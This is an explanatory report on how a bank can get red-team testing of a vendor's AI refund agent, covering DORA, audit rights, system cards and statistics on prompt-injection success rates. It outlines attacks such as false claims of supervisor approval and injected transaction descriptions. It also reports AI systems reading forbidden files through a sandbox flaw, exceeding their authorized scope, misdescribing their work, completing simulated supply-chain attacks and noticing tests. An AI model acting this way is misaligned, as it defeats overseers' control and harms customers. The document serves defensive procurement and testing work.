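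4. The two sides replay the attack together, and the company writes a plan for repairs.
5. The authority confirms in writing that the test met the requirements.

The largest banks must use outside testers. Other companies may use their own staff under certain conditions, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. Of the rules discussed here, DORA comes closest to the bank's illustrative clause, because a buyer can order an attack by outsiders and its supplier has to cooperate. DORA goes further than the clause by making the test mandatory, so a manager who would rather not know the results can't skip it. It also requires yearly testing of all systems that support critical functions, by independent testers who may be the company's own employees.

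The test is still about security. A prompt injection that moves money could easily be part of it, since a real criminal might try one and the payment system is a natural target. If the intelligence firm considers the bank's AI agent a likely way in, the red-teamers may spend days on it. But they have no reason to measure how often the agent refuses refunds to honest customers, or whether it treats customers worse when they write in Spanish. The testers could also get into the customer database with a stolen password and finish the twelve weeks without ever sending the agent a message.

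American bank regulators have paid more attention to the quality of a model's output. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, they told banks to validate the models they bought from vendors as well as their own. If a vendor kept its code secret, they said, the bank might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the results change) and on benchmarking the model against alternatives. In 2023 guidance, they also advised banks to consider audit rights when negotiating with suppliers. Banks therefore have a good reason to ask for a test, but neither document obliges the vendor to agree.

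### How a pooled test works

DORA lets several financial companies share one threat-led test when separate tests could harm a supplier's other customers or expose confidential data. The companies and the supplier agree to this in writing. The supplier hires an outside tester, and one of the companies directs the work for the group. The result then counts as a test by each company that took part.

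Since the late 2010s, a group of European banks and insurers called the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group has jointly audited large cloud hosts. One team visits the data centers and asks the questions, and the members share the answers.

In an invented example, twelve banks that use the integrator's refund agent could save money by sharing a test. Separate tests would cost $150,000 each, or $1.8 million in all. A larger shared test would cost $300,000, or $25,000 per bank. Each bank would then spend another $15,000 on its own refund policy, limits and documents, for a total of $40,000.

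The shared test can also estimate the common product's success rate more precisely. If 3,000 independent attempts produce no successes, the upper bound on that rate is about 0.1%, compared with about 1% for 300 attempts. That figure applies only to the configuration tested, so a bank that has loaded a badly worded refund policy could have a much higher rate. The extra $15,000 is therefore the part of the budget that a bank should be most reluctant to cut.

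When banks pool a test under DORA, the supplier signs the contract with the tester, so the banks' control over the test depends heavily on how firmly the lead bank directs the work. The other eleven banks must accept the scope it chooses. Because all twelve receive the findings, an attack that still works is more likely to leak.

### Do frontier providers offer matching terms?

The cloud hosts Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer contract terms written for customers that DORA covers, at least for their own services. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, which puts the suppliers under direct supervision. The list included those three hosts but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

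A bank that rents Claude through Amazon may therefore have a right to audit Amazon's service but no right to audit Anthropic. DORA's rules on subcontracting should help, because a supplier that supports a critical function must obtain the same access and audit rights from subcontractors that provide important parts of the service. Their effect in practice depends on whether the host counts the model's developer as a subcontractor. If Amazon runs the model entirely on its own servers, it could say that Anthropic licenses software and provides no service to the bank.

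OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms don't commit them to taking part in a customer's penetration test, so a bank that buys from them directly has to negotiate that commitment. Some banks may have done so. In December 2025 the Spanish bank BBVA announced that it would give ChatGPT Enterprise to all 120,000 of its employees. If employees use it to support a critical function, DORA requires BBVA's contract with OpenAI to include the stronger audit and testing terms. BBVA may have decided that none of their use does, and the contract is private.

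Companies initially classify their own functions, so a bank that badly wants a particular model has some incentive to call its use of that model unimportant. Supervisors can challenge the classification, but they have thousands of companies to watch.

### Insurance, health care and the EU AI Act

American insurance regulators ask for less. Their national association adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and many states have issued versions of it. Under the bulletin, an insurer that uses a vendor's AI should seek, where appropriate, a contract that gives it the right to audit the vendor or to receive audit reports from qualified outsiders. A vendor can therefore satisfy the bulletin with a report it commissioned itself. The vendor should also cooperate with regulators' inquiries, and the insurer remains responsible for any unfair decision the AI makes. European insurers are better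 placed because DORA covers them too.

In US health care, buyers have mostly received information rather than testing rights. A 2024 federal rule required developers of certified medical-records software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including how well it performed on outside data and how they had checked it for fairness. In late 2025 the government proposed dropping that requirement. A separate anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use in patient care, but gives them no new right against the vendor.

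Hospitals can manage without a testing right more easily than the bank can. The four health systems that checked Epic's sepsis model didn't have to attack it. They compared its scores with what later happened to their patients, using records they already had. The bank could similarly compare the agent's past refunds with its policy, but that would reveal only the tricks customers had already tried.

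The EU AI Act also gives buyers, such as banks, information about AI systems but gives only regulators the power to test them. Companies that sell high-risk systems must tell deployers how accurate and robust those systems are. Providers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build on them, and providers of the most powerful models must also run adversarial tests. The Commission can evaluate these most powerful models itself or appoint independent experts and demand access for them.

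One provision comes closer to a private right. An integrator that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, including AI models, covering the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. If the integrator needs to attack the model to show that its system is robust, it could argue that "technical access" includes permission to do so. The bank would benefit only indirectly, and only if its agent were high-risk, which a refund agent probably isn't.

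European privacy law contains an audit right that buyers tend to overlook. A company that processes personal data for a customer must let the customer, or an auditor the customer appoints, audit and inspect that processing. The bank could use this right to find out how its integrator handles customers' complaints and account details, but not to order a test that makes 300 attempts to get a forbidden refund.

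### What these buyers had

GSA could write the terms itself. It buys for much of the US government, and it gave its clause precedence over the vendor's own conditions, so a vendor that disliked the testing right had to lobby against it in public or give up the sales. GSA still made concessions on neutrality, liability and the clause's scope, but it kept the tests, which suggests that providers can tolerate some testing when the customer is important enough. This is weaker evidence that they would accept human red-teamers, since the reported wording doesn't require this.

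A European bank has less buying power than the US government, but DORA requires every bank to make the same demands. A provider can't tell one bank that its competitors never ask for testing rights, and if it refuses them all, it loses every contract for a critical function. The bank's negotiator also can't trade the right away for a discount. An ordinary buyer has to use its own bargaining power to get testing rights, and may prefer to use it to get a lower price.

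Both also had supporting institutions. Banks can hire from an established penetration-testing industry. DORA requires the testers to meet skill standards and carry insurance, and a supervisor checks that the test took place. A retailer or a small town with the same contract wording would have to find a competent tester, and nobody would hold it accountable if it never used the right.

The GSA clause can help other buyers obtain some of the same testing rights. An integrator that sells its agent to a federal agency under the clause has already accepted automated assessments and may have built an interface for them. If a private bank buying the same product asks for the same terms, the integrator would find it awkward to call them unworkable. The bank would still have to ask separately for testing by human attackers, for the right to choose an outside firm, and for the frontier provider's consent.

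## Can a vendor's own red-team results replace an outside test?

If the bank asks for a test, its integrator may instead send documents, probably the frontier provider's latest system card, a security certificate, and a few pages on the integrator's own red-teaming. The bank can read these in a few days, whereas an outside test takes weeks and costs money. The documents can replace part of a commissioned test, but not the part the bank needs most, mainly because even an honest provider has tested something other than the bank's agent.

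### What a buyer can get

Some of these documents are public, and others require a confidentiality agreement. Vendors rarely share the records a buyer would need to check their work.

| Document | How the bank gets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Public | The model, as the provider tested it around its release |
| Certificate | Public or on request | The company's procedures |
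| Penetration-test summary | On request, often in confidence | Servers, networks and accounts |
| Security audit report | In confidence | Security controls |
| Report by a tester the vendor hired | Usually a passage in the system card, with the full report open to negotiation | Whatever the vendor asked the tester to examine |
| Integrator's red-team results | By negotiation | The product, perhaps with its payment tool |
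| Full transcripts, including abandoned runs | Rarely available | Each attempt, whether it worked or not |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certificate under it means that an auditor has checked how a company assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks and deals with faults. A company could hold the certificate even if its AI agent paid refunds it was forbidden to pay, as long as the company had a proper process for handling the complaints.

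Security audit reports have a similar limit. American technology companies commonly give customers a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on their security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months. The bank should ask for a Type 2 report and check that it covers the payment connector, but the audit won't have tested whether someone can talk the agent into giving a refund.

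### Two system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Both companies have since released newer models, but an integrator that built its product in the fall may still be running a model covered by one of these cards, and its customers would then need that card.

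Most of the testing was internal. Anthropic's outside evaluators included METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. OpenAI lists the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deceptive behavior in models, and also worked with Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One model with two sets of safeguards, and each section names the set it tested | For jailbreaks, the model without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in production |
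| Attacks | Harmful requests, misuse of agents, and prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use | Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks, and direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Headline result on prompt injection | Its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark | Resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones |
| Testers | Mostly Anthropic, with some outsiders | Mostly OpenAI's own attack software, with some outsiders |
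| Missing for the bank | Customer service is not among the settings named for prompt injection | Current results for two older tests of connected apps and function calls |

OpenAI's indirect figure rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. That is a large improvement, but the 99.79% is an average over attacks, and OpenAI doesn't state the number of attacks alongside that figure. A fraudster can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, 300 attempts would give a 47% chance of at least one success.

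Real attack attempts aren't independent, as an older Anthropic card shows. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down attack success by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some targets presumably resisted every variation. The 47% figure for OpenAI's model is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

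These results also depend heavily on the setting. A bank that saw only the coding result would think the model was nearly invulnerable.

Another weakness of OpenAI's 99.79% score is that the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist prompt injection. The score therefore measures resistance to a kind of attacker that the model had been trained against. OpenAI is aware of the problem and took half the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that it had kept out of training. For prompt injection, it added Gray Swan's outside evaluation.

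The two tests that OpenAI dropped, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", no longer distinguished between recent models, which nearly always pass them. That is a fair reason to retire a test meant for comparing models, but a buyer would still have been glad to see a near-perfect score on these two. Judging by their names, they were the tests closest to the bank's agent, which calls a function to send money.

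The most useful finding for the bank is in another part of the card, where Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 "accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5". A customer who writes that a supervisor has already approved a refund is making such a claim. The finding doesn't include a rate for refunds, but the bank's tester could start by testing claims like this one.

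### Five conditions for substitution

The bank could reasonably accept a vendor's results in place of its own test if they met five conditions:

1. The vendor tested the version that the bank uses, with the same safeguards.
2. The attacks resemble those that the bank expects.
3. The vendor explains its method, including what counts as a failure and how many attempts it made.
4. The vendor has not held back unfavorable results.
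5. Nothing important has changed since the test.

Matching the version is harder than it looks because the model named in the contract may not write every reply. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another model sold with two sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers it. Complaints about late cards won't often trigger this.

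The safeguards in the vendor's test also need to match those in the buyer's deployment. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its own chat service, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. The bank's agent runs on the integrator's instructions and wouldn't get that benefit. OpenAI's jailbreak results err in the opposite direction, because its tests left out production safeguards that would have stopped some attacks. That omission probably matters less for refund fraud, because a provider's filters mainly target things like weapons and hacking. Results from the bare model may therefore be the better guide to how the bank's agent will respond.

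Outside testers chosen by the provider can also end up testing a system that differs from the one customers buy. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gave METR an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one it released. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Both choices were sensible for studying what a model could do at worst, but customers can't learn much from the results about the product on sale.

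The system cards fall furthest short on relevance. Providers rightly concentrate on catastrophic misuse, which could do far more damage than a refund agent can. OpenAI did test Astra in realistic workplace settings, which is closer to the bank's concern, and reports fewer unauthorized transactions than with its predecessor. But a model that exceeds its authority while trying to finish a task has a different fault from one that a dishonest customer has tricked, and fixing one fault may not help with the other.

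A method has to define failure, and people disagree about the definition. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an outside attacker announced that he had jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. In its September card, Anthropic states that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement concerns the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't rule out other failures, such as forbidden $40 refunds. A count of failures also depends on who checks the grades. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful goals, included an independent second check of every apparently successful attack. The bank should ask whether its vendor did the same.

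### Have the bad results been left out?

Providers do publish unflattering information about their own systems, and their internal tests can stop a launch. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. OpenAI corrected a set of health results in its Astra card less than three weeks after publishing the card. It also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because its own tests had found that the model did not stay reliably within its authorized scope or describe its work accurately to users.

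A company can leave unfavorable results out of its launch announcement even when it publishes them in the system card. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* compares the two documents for OpenAI's Astra. In the announcement, OpenAI said that the previous model had gone beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI left out less favorable findings by outside evaluators that it included in the card. One was the UK institute's finding that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. The two tests measured different things, so both sets of figures can be right. But a bank whose integrator forwarded only the announcement would have gotten the wrong impression, and it should insist on the card.

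A vendor may also leave a result out entirely, which is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A buyer can't detect this by reading more carefully. The bank can ask its vendor to confirm in writing that it has disclosed every test of a given kind, which at least makes an omission a breach of contract. An integrator can confirm this for its own tests, but a frontier provider probably won't do so for one bank.

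### How long do the results last?

Anthropic replaced its September models after 69 days, and OpenAI replaced Astra after 75. In between, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reported new results for an October update to two smaller models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered another model less than three weeks later. The two smaller models kept their names after the update, so an integrator that tells the bank its agent runs on "GPT-6 Sol" has not told the bank which results apply.

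Newer models aren't always safer, so an old result can't serve as a minimum. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. As quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and then adjusting when the new models refuse high-risk requests. An integrator that upgraded in November for better performance could have lost some resistance to attack, and a bank still relying on the September card wouldn't know.

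Attackers change as well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that GPT-6.2 went on open sale with cybersecurity abilities comparable to those OpenAI had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. A fraudster can use a model like that to write and refine attacks on the bank. Even if the bank's agent has not changed since August, it might be easier to beat in December.

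Models have also become better at noticing tests, which affects both vendors' own tests and commissioned ones. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. OpenAI saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. The bank's tester has one advantage, though, because it can build its cases from real complaints and later compare the results with the agent's live records.

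### What the cards tell the bank

Applied to the bank's agent, the two September cards answer some questions well and others not at all:

| The bank's question | Answered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model resist hidden instructions better than the provider's earlier ones? | Yes | Both providers report this, on their own choice of tests |
| Will the model help a customer build a weapon? | Largely | Providers test this in far more depth than the bank could afford |
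| Will the agent believe a customer who claims a supervisor's approval? | Partly | Anthropic reports a general tendency, with no rate for refunds |
| Can a merchant's transaction description trigger a payment? | Partly | Both test indirect prompt injection, but not through this payment tool |
| Will a persistent attacker get through in the end? | Partly | OpenAI lets attackers retry, but they are seeking harmful information |
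| Does the payment connector reject $51? | No | The integrator built the connector |
| How often does the agent turn down an honest claim? | No | The answer depends on the bank's policy and customers |
| Does a complaint in Spanish get the same decision? | No | Anthropic's language benchmarks don't involve refund decisions |
| Do staff notice a misleading summary? | No | No provider has tested the bank's staff |

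The first two rows help the bank choose a model. They also save money, because the bank can tell its tester to skip weapons, advanced hacking and most of the other subjects a system card covers. A provider with its own attack software, unreleased models and a large computing budget will test those subjects better than a firm hired for a month.

A better system card would change some of the "partly" rows to "yes", but even an honest and skilled provider could not do this for the last four rows, because those answers depend on things the provider doesn't have.

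### How much should the vendor's numbers count?

When a vendor's results partly answer a question, the bank might want to combine them with its own. In a made-up example, the bank's tester makes 200 independent attempts to get a forbidden refund, and one succeeds. The vendor reports 2 successes in 1,000 similar attempts on its own setup.

The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which means that before any testing the bank treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Let w be the fraction of the vendor's data that the bank counts. If w is 0, the bank ignores the vendor, and if w is 1, it treats the vendor's attempts as if its own tester had made them. The estimated failure rate is:

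(1 + 1 + 2w) ÷ (2 + 200 + 1,000w)

On the left, the first 1 comes from the prior, the second counts the bank's own failure, and 2w counts the vendor's failures after discounting. On the right, the 2 comes from the prior and the other terms count attempts. Statisticians call this way of discounting someone else's data a power prior.

| How the bank treats the vendor's data | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper bound |
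|---|---|---|
| Ignores them (w = 0) | 0.99% | 2.3% |
| Counts them for a tenth (w = 0.1) | 0.73% | 1.7% |
| Counts them in full (w = 1) | 0.33% | 0.6% |

The bank's illustrative contract requires a failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. The agent fails this requirement in the first two rows and meets it in the third. It would start to pass at a weight of about 0.4. The bank's decision to turn on the refund tool could therefore depend on the weight, which nobody has measured.

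The vendor's report can't supply that number, because the weight describes how closely the vendor's setup resembles the bank's, and the vendor has seen only its own. The bank's 200 attempts can't determine it either. If the true rate at the bank were the vendor's 0.2%, the tester would see at least one success about a third of the time. If the true rate were 2%, the tester would see one success or none about 9% of the time. One success in 200 attempts therefore fits 0.2% better but doesn't rule out 2%.

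Competent testers can disagree even about the same model. Thezvi notes that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biology abilities suggested little change from the previous model, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. If results can differ that much for one model, a bank should be slow to assume that a result from a different system applies to its own.

Giving the vendor's results a low weight also doesn't correct any bias in them. If the vendor ran its attempts behind a filter that the bank's agent lacks, its results will be too favorable. Weighting them at one tenth still makes the estimate too favorable, though by less.

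The bank should choose the weight before it sees the vendor's figures. Otherwise, a manager trying to meet a launch date will find reasons to choose 0.4. The bank should also record an estimate that excludes the vendor's data, so that a regulator or the next tester can see how much the conclusion depends on that data.

### When the integrator did the testing

An integrator's report is the best candidate to replace an outside test. An integrator that has attacked its own product, with the refund tool connected to a dummy payment system, has tested nearly the same system the buyer uses. It also knows which release it tested and can describe the attacks, so its report could easily meet the conditions on version, relevance and method.

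A vendor may still disclose its results selectively. One bank's purchase matters little to a frontier provider, but the integrator may depend on the sale and so may have more reason to withhold bad results. Its engineers may also overlook the same weaknesses in testing that they overlooked when writing the standing instructions, since they tend to attack the ones they had already thought of.

The bank can check part of such a report cheaply by asking for the attacks themselves. Its tester then picks some at random from those that the integrator reported as failures and runs them on the bank's own copy. If 5% of them actually work there, a random 60 will reveal at least one with a probability of about 95%:

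1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

This would take a day or two. It could reveal careless grading, or a difference between the integrator's copy and the bank's. It would also give the bank some evidence for choosing the weight in the earlier calculation, although 60 attempts can detect only a large difference. It wouldn't reveal attacks that the integrator deleted from the list or never tried.

So the bank still needs some attacks that the integrator didn't choose, but it may need fewer. If the re-run matches the report, the tester can spend most of its time on new attacks and on the bank's own refund policy. If it doesn't, the bank should disregard the report and commission a full test. A pooled test with the integrator's other customers could serve the same purpose with less risk of selective disclosure.

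### Outside checks on the vendor

Several efforts aim to make providers' safety claims easier to trust. A bank could reasonably give a provider's evidence more weight based on their results, but none of these efforts examines the bank's deployment.

The most ambitious is the audit of frontier developers that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. It would also cover a company's governance and the models it uses only internally. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor gets more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to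 affect their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Two of their ideas would be especially useful to the bank. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the provider prefers, which would make selective disclosure harder. Each finding would also state its assumptions and lapse automatically once those assumptions no longer held. A system card has no expiry date, so a buyer can go on citing one long after the provider has changed the model.

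The proposal would also have governments require such audits when they buy AI, which could spread the practice to private buyers. But it excludes integrators, so an audit could show that OpenAI had measured prompt injection honestly, and the bank would still know nothing about its integrator's payment connector.

Published scores are cheaper to use but easier to misunderstand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' written policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

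These grades are for written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may do more or less than its documents describe. A bank that chose Anthropic over Cohere for its refund agent because of these scores would be relying on a comparison of policies about disasters. The scores are more useful as a warning about vague promises. Many of the policies contained phrases such as "as appropriate", which let the company decide later what it has promised, and the bank will find the same phrases in its integrator's contract.

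Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for internal audit, a gap that the White House has since tried to narrow. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their promise puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.)

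It is too early to judge these audits. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check. The emphasis on internal controls suggests that auditors will examine company practices more than models. An auditor might confirm that a provider followed its own release procedure, which would make its system card more believable. The bank should ask whether customers will be able to read the auditors' reports, since this matters a great deal to a buyer.

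| Effort | Company practices | Models | The bank's deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes | No | No |
| Frontier audit, as proposed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scores by Stelling and colleagues | Written commitments only | No | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Internal controls | Unclear | No |

### What to request, and what to test anyway

The bank should ask its integrator for:

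- the exact model version and release that it tested, and every difference from the version it will supply;
- its own red-team results for the product with the refund tool connected, with the number of attempts and successes for each kind of attack;
- the attacks themselves, including those that failed, and the rule it used to decide what counted as a failure;
- a signed statement that it has left out no test of the refund function, with a reason for each run it discarded;
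- the frontier provider's system card for that version, with any later corrections;
- any reports from outside testers, in full if their contracts allow it;
- a promise to send new results whenever the model, instructions, filters or tools change.

An integrator that has done the work can send most of this within a week. If it can't say how many attacks it tried, the bank has learned, without spending any money, that the results may be unreliable.

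Good answers would let the bank drop several parts of its own test. It wouldn't need to check whether the model gives out dangerous knowledge or test the provider's servers. It could probably also skip a broad comparison of models, unless it is still choosing one.

The bank still needs other tests, however good the documents are. The tester should try to trick the agent through both the chat and the transaction descriptions, starting with false claims of approval. It should run past complaints through the agent, in the languages that customers use, to see how many honest claims it turns down. The bank also needs the direct checks of the payment connector and of the staff who review larger refunds. If the bank can run only one of these tests, it should test the connector, because a working limit there caps the loss from each payment even when every other safeguard fails.
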